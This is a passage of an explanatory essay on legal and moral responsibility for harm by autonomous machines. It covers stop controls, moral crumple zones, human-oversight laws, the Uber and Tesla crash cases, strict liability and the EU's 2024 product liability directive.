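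**Knowledge.** Without the two complaints, the manager has a good excuse, unless a routine check would have revealed the danger. The maker may have less of an excuse. If the robot's nightly reports to the maker show it passing closer and closer to people, the maker should have noticed. But if there was no warning, and the robot's first close pass broke the packer's ankle, nobody is to blame for failing to stop it, and only the freezing argument is left. If the maker had tested the robot carefully and had good reason to think it would keep its distance, the injury may be nobody's fault.

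**Time.** The colleague by the red button is not to blame if the robot came round the bench one second before it hit the packer, but probably would be after watching it head straight for the packer for ten seconds. Porter describes a similar problem in a self-driving car that asks its passenger to take over but gives her fewer seconds than she needs, so it hits a child. An operator in that position has a stop control but can't use it in time.

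If the warehouse sent urgent medicines to hospitals and had no other way to move them, the manager might have been right to keep the robot running, but should have slowed it down or kept people out of its way.

Freezing the robot remotely on Tuesday would not have prevented the injury, because the robot had already learned to cut the corner and a freeze would have preserved the habit. The maker would have had to freeze it before the third week or restore weights saved before then. The maker's ability to freeze the robot at any time therefore does not mean that a freeze would have helped when the danger came to light.

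**Duty.** A visitor standing by the button would not have the manager's kind of duty. Morally, they should still press it if they can see what is about to happen, just as a passer-by should phone for help after a car crash. The law in common-law countries usually does not require strangers to rescue one another. The maker's own arrangements can also create a duty. If it sells the robot with a promise to monitor it day and night, it must act on what the monitoring reveals.

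### The last clear chance

Common-law courts used to give great weight to who had the last opportunity to avoid an accident. This rule grew out of contributory negligence, a harsh doctrine under which injured people who had been even slightly careless could recover nothing. In *Davies v Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a fast-moving wagon ran over it. The court allowed him to recover his loss because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. American courts developed this into the doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless claimant recover in full if the defendant had the last clear opportunity to prevent the harm and negligently failed to take it.

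Suppose a visiting delivery driver walks into the robot's lane while looking at a phone. The manager sees this on a camera and has plenty of time to suspend the robot, but does nothing. Under contributory negligence alone, the driver would get no compensation, while the last clear chance rule would allow compensation for the full loss. Under comparative fault, the system that has largely replaced both rules, a court divides the loss according to each side's share of the fault. If the driver lost $50,000 and was 30% at fault, the manager's side would pay $35,000.

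Parliament introduced this kind of division in Britain in 1945, and most American states adopted versions of it later in the century. When the Supreme Court of California did so in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), it also abolished last clear chance. The doctrine had softened an all-or-nothing rule, and courts no longer needed it once they could divide a loss. It was also unfair, because it could put the whole loss on one of two careless parties merely because that party could have acted last. A few American states still bar careless claimants from recovering and keep last clear chance as an exception.

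Courts used the last clear chance doctrine to settle disputes between an injured person and a defendant, not among several defendants. But the control view would repeat the doctrine's mistake if it put all the blame on the last person who could have stopped the machine, the colleague at the red button, and none on the maker or manager.

Several people can be responsible for the same harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was also unstable, and its designers had left out useful safeguards. It is hard to say how responsible each person was, but that does not mean nobody was responsible.

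### Stopping a machine is not the same as controlling it

Being able to pull the emergency cord doesn't make a train passenger the driver. Similarly, someone with a stop control can choose whether a machine runs but may have no influence over what it does while running. The manager could switch off the warehouse robot but could not make it take the corner more widely.

Champagne gives a stronger version of this objection about makers. If a robot is truly autonomous, he argues, even a perfectly ethical company could not determine what it does after release. In his view, this breaks the causal link between the company and the harm. He would therefore press companies either to keep such robots off the market or to publicly accept the consequences before releasing them.

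But the maker's decision to leave learning on still helped to cause the injury, even though nobody at the company chose the route, because the warehouse robot would not otherwise have learned to cut the corner. Champagne limits his argument to robots with something like free will, which the warehouse case doesn't require. His remedy also assumes that people can be answerable for releasing a machine without controlling everything it does, and the freezing argument relies on little more than that.

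The objection does limit what we can infer from a stop control. The manager is to blame for leaving a dangerous robot running, which is usually less serious than deliberately driving it into someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control people need to keep human responsibility from "evaporating". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt the idea of meaningful human control and say that, beyond supervising a machine, operators must understand how it works and how they can influence it in the light of the relevant moral reasons. The manager lacked that kind of control over the robot's route but did not need it to act on Monday's complaints.

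## The view that an off switch puts the blame on the wrong person

If a warehouse robot breaks a packer's ankle while a colleague is standing next to the off switch, an investigator may conclude that the colleague could have prevented the injury. Finding out whether the colleague had time to act takes more work. On the misplaced-blame view, people often skip that work, which benefits the companies and agencies that chose the machine.

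People who hold this view think someone is responsible, usually a person further from the machine, such as a designer or a manager. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that some harms are nobody's responsibility. People who hold this view can accept the control view's conditions for blaming someone who did not stop a system, but they doubt that people who are handed a stop control usually meet those conditions.

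### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. A company may arrange this deliberately, but Elish thinks it can also happen by accident.

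Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Work on a clogged pipe set off an automatic shutdown. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

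Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The managers could therefore have stopped it too, and they had far more time to do so than the operators did.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The stall warning made matters worse because it went silent at extreme angles, where the computer treated its readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes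 and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Aviation rules also focus on the pilot. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that when a bad handover between autopilot and pilot causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

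Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while its screen showed that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

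Headlines can show whom people blamed, but not how much of that blame was deserved. Elish herself says the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, so some of the criticism of them may have been fair. Calling blame misplaced requires knowing what someone in that position could reasonably have done.

### Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, such as noticing that the machine has failed and taking over from it.

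People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Bainbridge observed that even a highly motivated person can pay proper attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Operators also lose skill because they seldom do the task by hand. If a machine needs someone to step in once in 10,000 hours, an operator who watches it for 1,600 hours a year will have to do so about once every six years. When the alarm sounds, something unusual has happened, and the operator has to diagnose it quickly with skills they have hardly used. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

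Later research on pilots and drivers supports her. Elish cites work showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in planes they mainly had to monitor. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study of 32 people in a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When the automation reached its limits in a bend, all of them drifted into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took longer partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

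In a second test, the car braked for no reason. Drivers could override this by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not, although the researchers had given half of the group the kind of information about the system that a car's manual would contain. The study was small and used a simulator. Even so, if all 32 people fail to keep a car in its lane, it would be unreasonable to blame the next driver who fails in the same bend.

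Some engineers have decided not to rely on such a handover. According to Elish, Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not solve the problem of a car that handles everything except the hardest moments.

### Laws that require a human check

Governments often require a person to check what an algorithm recommends. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents on this subject, 23 of them laws or bills. The European Union's data protection law restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if they receive "meaningful human review".

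Green argues that these rules have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the rules expect, and they often rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. The rules also make it easier to adopt a faulty tool, because the human check looks like protection. If the tool then does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the junior official who approved the decision.

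A judge who receives a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend usually has more time to respond than a driver whose car is leaving its lane. But the extra time does not help much if the judge cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one. Green's review covers people who approve or reject individual decisions, so it supports the view that this kind of oversight puts the blame on the wrong person. It is weaker evidence about someone who only has to notice that a machine has gone wrong and switch it off.

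Using an algorithm can also shift blame away from the person who relies on it. Awad and Levine (2020), who study how people assess crashes involving automated cars, mention a suspicion that some judges use risk scores to reduce their own responsibility if a person they release commits a crime.

Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human check works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. This process would be slow, and public approval would not guarantee a good decision. But the agency would have to show that an official can check the algorithm effectively before anyone blames the official for failing to do so.

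### Experiments on who gets the blame

Awad and Levine asked people to judge imaginary crashes involving a car with a main driver and a standby driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the most relevant case, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the standby driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

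In the second of their five studies, they compared these cars with an ordinary car and a fully automated one, using 779 Americans recruited online. The table gives the average ratings, which combine blame with causal responsibility. These ratings come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or its maker |
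|---|---|---|---|
| Person | None | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person | Machine | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine | Person | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine | None (the person is a passenger) | 32.6 | 75.6 |

In the last two rows, the person's blame rating more than doubles when they supervise the self-driving car instead of riding as a passenger. This is partly fair, because the supervisor failed at a task that the passenger never had. But the rating of the car or its maker falls by 16 points, although the car makes the same mistake. Providing a backup justifies blaming the manufacturer less only if the backup had a realistic chance of preventing the crash.

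In the first study, when the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants gave a machine a rating of 83.9 and a person 86.9, so they were not lenient towards machines in general. When the person and the machine both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more, whether the person was driving or standing by. Having the last chance to act therefore did not consistently bring more blame. The results support the idea that people blame a machine less when a human is present, but they do not show that people blame someone *because* that person held the final switch.

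The size of the effect also varies a lot. The person's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies, and about 11 points higher in a fourth study, in which 375 people read realistic newspaper articles. When Awad and Levine repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points. They conclude that juries may be biased towards excusing carmakers when both driver and car make a mistake. A 2.6-point difference on a 100-point scale is weak support for that prediction, even though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

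Awad and Levine told participants that the standby driver made a mistake, but not whether a real person could have avoided it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this more directly. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled its driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

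In one story, Robyn was watching the road. In the others, Robyn had been distracted for a short or a long time, either by choosing to do something else, such as look for a podcast, or because Robyn's mind had wandered. Participants understood that distraction left Robyn less aware and less able to avoid the crash. But this perceived loss of ability did not measurably reduce the responsibility they assigned to Robyn, and they did not shift it to the manufacturer. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's rating was about 56 points below Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the car's was about 65 points below.

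This is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who starts looking for a podcast while supervising a car has caused their own loss of ability, just as the drunk driver did by getting behind the wheel. Many participants reasoned this way, writing that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. Their reasoning resembles Matthias's account of how a manual transfers responsibility to an operator.

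The participants' judgement of the driver whose mind wandered is harder to defend. Nobody decides to daydream, and long periods of uneventful watching make it more likely. Yet participants held this driver about as responsible as the one who chose to do something else. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have missed the difference. Most participants had little or no experience of such cars, and the researchers did not tell them how bad people are at this kind of supervision. People who knew that might judge Robyn differently.

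Beckers and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no way to override the automation. People therefore seem to care about whether a control exists, and much less about whether anyone could have used it in time. This is the best experimental support for the misplaced-blame view, though it comes from imaginary car crashes. Awad and Levine expect similar patterns among doctors, judges and factory workers who share decisions with machines, but did not test this.

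*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, which covers 2015 to 2025, found that press reports mentioned distraction in 28.7% of crashes involving partly automated vehicles and 9.8% of crashes involving other vehicles. Drivers of partly automated cars may pay less attention, as Bainbridge would have expected. Reporters may also be quicker to mention distraction when a human was supposed to be supervising the car. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

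### The Uber and Tesla cases

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to watch its systems and take over in an emergency. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver.

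Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, said in a preliminary report that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up disabled this whenever the car drove itself. In its final report in 2019, the board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

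A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. Another prosecutor's office charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The only person convicted was the one nearest the machine, as Elish had feared. But the driver had neglected the task Uber was paying her to do, so she was not blameless.

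A civil court can divide fault more finely than a criminal court. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car hit a parked SUV at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury found in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

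The jury put the two victims' losses at about $129 million. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo for its 33% share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo. Tesla owed nearly $243 million in total, despite having the smaller share of the fault, because the punitive damages were meant to punish its own conduct.

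Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company blames the driver's recklessness. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. The appeal was still undecided in autumn 2026.

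The victims' side replies that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, Tesla helped cause the inattention it blames him for. Elish describes a similar mixed message from 2015, when Elon Musk said a new Tesla feature was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

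These jurors held the carmaker partly at fault, although Awad and Levine had feared that juries might excuse it. They gave the driver twice as large a share, which may well be fair, since he was looking for his phone at 62 miles per hour. But this is only one verdict. The Independent notes that many similar lawsuits against Tesla ended before trial, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* cites a report that Tesla settled at least four more after the verdict, so nobody knows how juries would have divided the fault in those cases.

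### When the supervisor really is to blame

Some people are well placed to supervise machines. An engineer in a control room might get warnings ten minutes ahead, practise regularly for emergencies, and have permission to shut the plant down without asking anyone. If this engineer ignores an alarm to finish watching a film, most people would rightly blame them. It is also fair to blame the warehouse manager, who ignored two clear complaints.

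A driver may even have caused the crash by taking control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Whatever the reason, this was not a failure to correct the car's mistake.

Paying someone to watch a machine doesn't make them able to control it. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car. Elish's cases suggest checking what operators could know and do. The Therac-25 technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it. Workers may also have permission to stop a machine but be discouraged from doing so. If a factory cuts a worker's bonus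 whenever they halt the line without good cause, that worker will hesitate even when the stop button works.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person with the same training would have done better. If most would have failed too, the job is probably to blame. The drivers who all left their lane in the simulator are a clear example. Organisations can run this test before an accident by staging faults without warning and counting how many supervisors stop the machine in time. If 95 out of 100 do, a supervisor who misses a similar fault while watching a film has a poor excuse, but if only 10 do, the organisation knows that its safeguard does not work.

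The result depends on when the substitute takes over. Another safety driver who was watching the road in Tempe might well have braked in time. But a substitute who had spent many shifts alone in a car that mostly drove itself might also have been looking away. The first comparison supports blaming the driver for what she did that night, and the second supports blaming Uber for giving her that job without better safeguards. She could deserve some blame and still be a scapegoat if convicting her allowed Uber to escape its share.

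## The view that payment for harm should not depend on who held the switch

On the no-fault view, the law should settle in advance who pays when a robot injures a worker, and that party should pay whether or not it could have stopped the robot. A packer with a broken ankle loses wages and has medical bills. If her compensation depends on blame, she has to wait while a court works out what the robot's maker knew, why the manager ignored Monday's complaints, and how many seconds the colleague by the button had to press it. If the court decides everyone behaved reasonably, she gets nothing.

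The view is only about money. Someone can accept it and still think that the manager deserves blame, or that nobody does. An insurer's payment doesn't excuse the manager, and Matthias himself is content for taxes and insurance to cover accidents that are nobody's fault.

Some countries already pay injured people whether or not anyone was at fault. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which began in 1974, covers injuries from almost every kind of accident, and in exchange people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. Many countries have similar schemes for injuries at work, so the packer might well claim there first. Such schemes pay reliably, but unless the robot's maker has to contribute more when its robots injure more people, they give it little reason to build safer ones. Strict liability is meant to compensate the injured and give the maker that reason.

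### Who should pay

Under Marino and Tamburrini's principle, whoever takes the profit should bear the losses. The maker and the warehouse both earn money from a faster robot, while the packer gets the same wage and a greater risk of injury, so it seems unfair to leave her with the loss. But the principle does not settle whether the maker or the warehouse should pay.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered another basis in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should be just and, within that limit, should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The law should therefore often charge an accident to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could reduce this total at the least expense. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost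 of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A court applying this test does not have to decide what that party should have done.

The cheapest cost avoider is often not the person nearest the switch. The colleague can save one packer once by reacting quickly, but the maker can change the software and alter how every robot of that model takes a corner. If a short fence would protect the packers for less money than the software change, the cheapest cost avoider is the warehouse.

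### How the rule affects the maker's decision

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance, over its working life, of causing an accident that costs the victims 1,000,000. The expected harm is 100,000. A remote stop control, with staff to watch for warnings, would cost the maker 40,000 and reduce the chance to 3% and the expected harm to 30,000. The stop is worth building, because the total cost falls from 100,000 to 70,000. Whether the maker builds it depends on who pays for the harm.

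| Rule | Maker's expected cost with the stop | Maker's expected cost without it | Maker's choice | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who keep control pay | 70,000 | 0 | Leave it out | 100,000 |
| Strict liability | 70,000 | 100,000 | Build it | 0 |
| Negligence, if leaving out the stop counts as careless | 40,000 | 70,000 to 100,000 | Build it | 30,000 |

Under the first rule, the maker gains by making its robot impossible to stop. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm whether or not the robot can be stopped, so it builds the stop because that is cheaper. The last row gives a range because the result depends on whether a careless maker must also pay for accidents that the stop would not have prevented.

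The example counts against a law that makes people pay *because* they kept a stop control, but it does not defeat the more careful version of the control view, under which a maker can be at fault for failing to provide a stop. In the table, a negligence rule that recognises this fault also leads the maker to build the stop.

Strict liability has the advantage that the court does not need to estimate what a stop would cost or how much harm it would prevent. Under negligence, the court has to judge whether a stop that costs 40,000 would prevent enough harm to be worth it, and the maker has most of the evidence. If the court wrongly concludes that the stop would prevent only 30,000 of harm, it will excuse the maker for leaving it out. Under strict liability, the maker can use its own estimate, which is probably better.

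Strict liability still does not lead makers to build every safeguard. If the stop cost 80,000, the maker would leave it out and expect to pay 100,000 in compensation, which is less than the 110,000 it would pay with the stop. Some people will object to treating a broken ankle as a business expense. That is a good reason to keep some safety duties whatever they cost, but it does not justify leaving the packer unpaid.

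### When strict liability does harm

Strict liability can lead the maker to build the stop, but it can also lead the maker to give up the robot. Suppose each robot earns the maker 60,000 before it pays for stops or accidents. Under strict liability, the maker would lose at least 10,000 on each robot, so it would no longer sell them. If nobody else gains from the robots, this is the right outcome, because they cost more than they are worth. But suppose the robots deliver medicines, and patients gain a further 50,000 from quicker treatment that nobody pays the maker for. Each robot is then worth 110,000 and costs 70,000, so strict liability has taken a useful machine off the market. Under negligence, the maker would build the stop and keep selling at a profit of 20,000 per robot, while victims would bear the remaining 30,000 of expected harm.

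The economist Steven Shavell compared negligence and strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence rule makes people take care when they do something risky but doesn't discourage them from doing it too often, whereas strict liability does. This helps if companies would otherwise use robots wherever they save a few minutes, but does damage if most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the company.

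Strict liability can also fall on a party that cannot reduce the risk cheaply. Suppose the warehouse could spend 10,000 on a fence that lowers the expected harm to 20,000, for a total cost of 30,000. If the maker pays for every accident, the warehouse has little financial reason to buy the fence. The maker could offer a lower price to customers with fences, but it has to know where its robots work. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may not know who is using the model.

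Strict liability also works less well when a company cannot pay for the harm it does. If the robot's maker has only 200,000, that is the most it can lose, even though an accident costs 1,000,000. Its expected loss without the stop is 10% of 200,000, or 20,000, so a stop costing 40,000 is no longer worth buying. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer charges more for a robot without a stop. Without insurance, strict liability works worst for a small developer whose system could do enormous damage.

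### Charging the party with more control

Lawmakers have often tied no-fault payment to who had control. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, recommended strict liability for technologies used in public places that can typically cause significant harm. The "operator" would pay, defined as whoever controls the risk and benefits from the technology. This could be a company far from the machine rather than the person who runs or watches it.

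A delivery robot on a public pavement could have two such operators. The delivery company that decides to send it out is the "frontend" operator, and the maker, if it keeps adjusting how the robot behaves, is the "backend" operator. The group proposed that whichever has more control over the risk should pay. It reasoned that the more autonomous a system is, the less the person who starts it controls what it does, so the maker would often have to pay.

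The person hit by the robot would not have to prove that anyone failed to stop it, which is a clear improvement on a pure control rule. But the maker might still gain by removing its remote freeze, because it could then argue that the delivery company had more control and should pay. One of them would compensate the injured person either way, but the robot would have lost a safeguard.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives, which are laws that EU member states must write into their own legislation. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault as the basis for claims but made it easier to prove that the fault had led to the harm. For high-risk systems, the relevant faults included a provider's failure to withdraw or recall a system when EU rules required it, and a user's failure to suspend one. Treating these failures as faults was close to a legal version of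 the stopping argument. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. National law therefore still governs most claims based on fault.

### Learning and updates in the EU's product liability law

The other proposal became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the original wording, which was "after 9 December".

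Under the directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so courts still have to decide how safe a robot must be. The directive is milder than the strict liability in the table because a robot with a good stop control might injure someone without being defective, and the injured person would then have no claim under the directive.

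The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires courts to consider any ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether a product is defective. According to its recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, a maker whose design allows a product to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay when that behaviour hurts someone. Matthias took a machine's unpredictability as grounds for releasing its maker from responsibility, but European product liability law treats the decision to sell an unpredictable machine as a reason to make the maker pay.

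The recitals also cover learning that substantially modifies a product. The law then treats the product as if it had gone on the market again when it changed, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. Under the directive's general test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A robot that learned to carry bins a little faster would probably not meet this test.

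Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, and the recitals give machine-learning algorithms as an example. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises the software, or is merely able to supply updates. The maker of the warehouse robot therefore could not defend itself by showing that the robot learned to cut the corner in its third week.

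The defence also fails if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe, provided the update was within the manufacturer's control. On Tuesday, the manufacturer could have sent the robot an update that restored its weights from the second week. Unlike the manager, the manufacturer could be liable for not doing so even if nobody had told it about the near misses. According to the recitals, the directive creates no duty to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable under this rule if the owner fails to install one. Separate product safety laws can impose duties to build or use a stop.

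These rules bring back part of the incentive in the first row of the table, since a maker that can no longer update its robots has a stronger argument that it is not responsible for a later defect. The incentive is weaker here because the maker still supplied the learning software, and a court could find that a robot that keeps learning around people, with no way to correct it, was defective when it left the factory.

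Under the directive, a manufacturer also owes the injured person full compensation when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, though national law may let it recover part of this from the third party. The warehouse manager's failure to stop the machine would therefore not reduce the packer's claim against the manufacturer. In the *Benavides* case in Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the victims' losses because the jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver. Under the directive, if the car was defective, the driver's share of the fault would not have reduced what the victims could claim from Tesla.

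Inattentive supervision is not a complete defense for the manufacturer either. According to the recitals, the foreseeable use of a machine includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by "a lack of concentration", and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Bainbridge's observation that people cannot watch a quiet display for long would therefore help someone who sues the manufacturer. But a court may reduce or refuse payment if the injured person was also at fault.

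A maker might hesitate to recall a robot it has doubts about for fear of admitting a defect. Courts may take a recall into account, but under the recitals it should not by itself create a presumption of a defect. Releasing an improved version does not prove that the old one was defective either.

### What the directive leaves uncovered

A manufacturer can still avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This development risk defence is the part of the directive closest to the gap view. It should be hard to use for a learning robot, because engineers already know that such robots can learn dangerous shortcuts, and the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular accident. Courts have not yet decided how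 specifically to describe a defect that a machine learned.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Matthias's executive, stuck on the 34th floor while an important meeting went ahead, would have no claim under it. Someone who lost only money because an AI system wrongly rejected their application for financial aid would also have no claim under it, though other laws might help them.

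Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability, because lawmakers did not want to hamper research. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects the software causes. The exemption may protect some developers who publish AI models for anyone to download. These developers cannot recall a model once they have released it.

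If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, but the directive does not require them to. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament asked the government, without binding it, to examine a privately funded compensation fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

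### How far member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several looked certain to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its new act on 27 October.

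On December 4, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had indicated that it would be on time. The same day, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a post on an Austrian business blog, reported that Austria had finished consulting on a draft in November but its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules under the UK's agreement with the EU, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found no significant progress there as of September.

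These delays matter to injured people because they generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect. If a country is late, its courts will mostly have to apply existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive where they can. Even countries that are on time will keep the older rules for products already on the market. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two sets of rules will probably run side by side for about ten years.

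The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, so a Finnish manufacturer could have to pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products. For complicated products, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Under the recitals, someone injured by an AI system need not explain how it works to qualify. Finland and Sweden propose to make this presumption easier to obtain, but it is unclear whether they may, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

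### California's rule against blaming the machine

California has taken a narrower approach. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This blocks the simplest legal use of the gap view, but it does not make anyone pay without fault. Under the law, defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was not foreseeable, and point to other people who were at fault. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove it, and one who relies on California's existing strict liability for defective products must still show a defect and, in some cases, that the software counts as a product.

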